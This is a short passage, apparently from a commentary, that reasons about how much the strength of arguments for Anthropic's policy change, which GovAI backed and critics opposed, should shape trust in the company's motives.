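Someone who finds the case for the change as strong as GovAI does should start with more trust in Anthropic's motives than someone who agrees with the critics that it gave up too early, because strong reasons are more likely to have been enough by themselves to change the company's mind. Motivated reasoning can also lead to a correct conclusion, so even a skeptic about Anthropic's motives could agree that the new policy is better than the old one.
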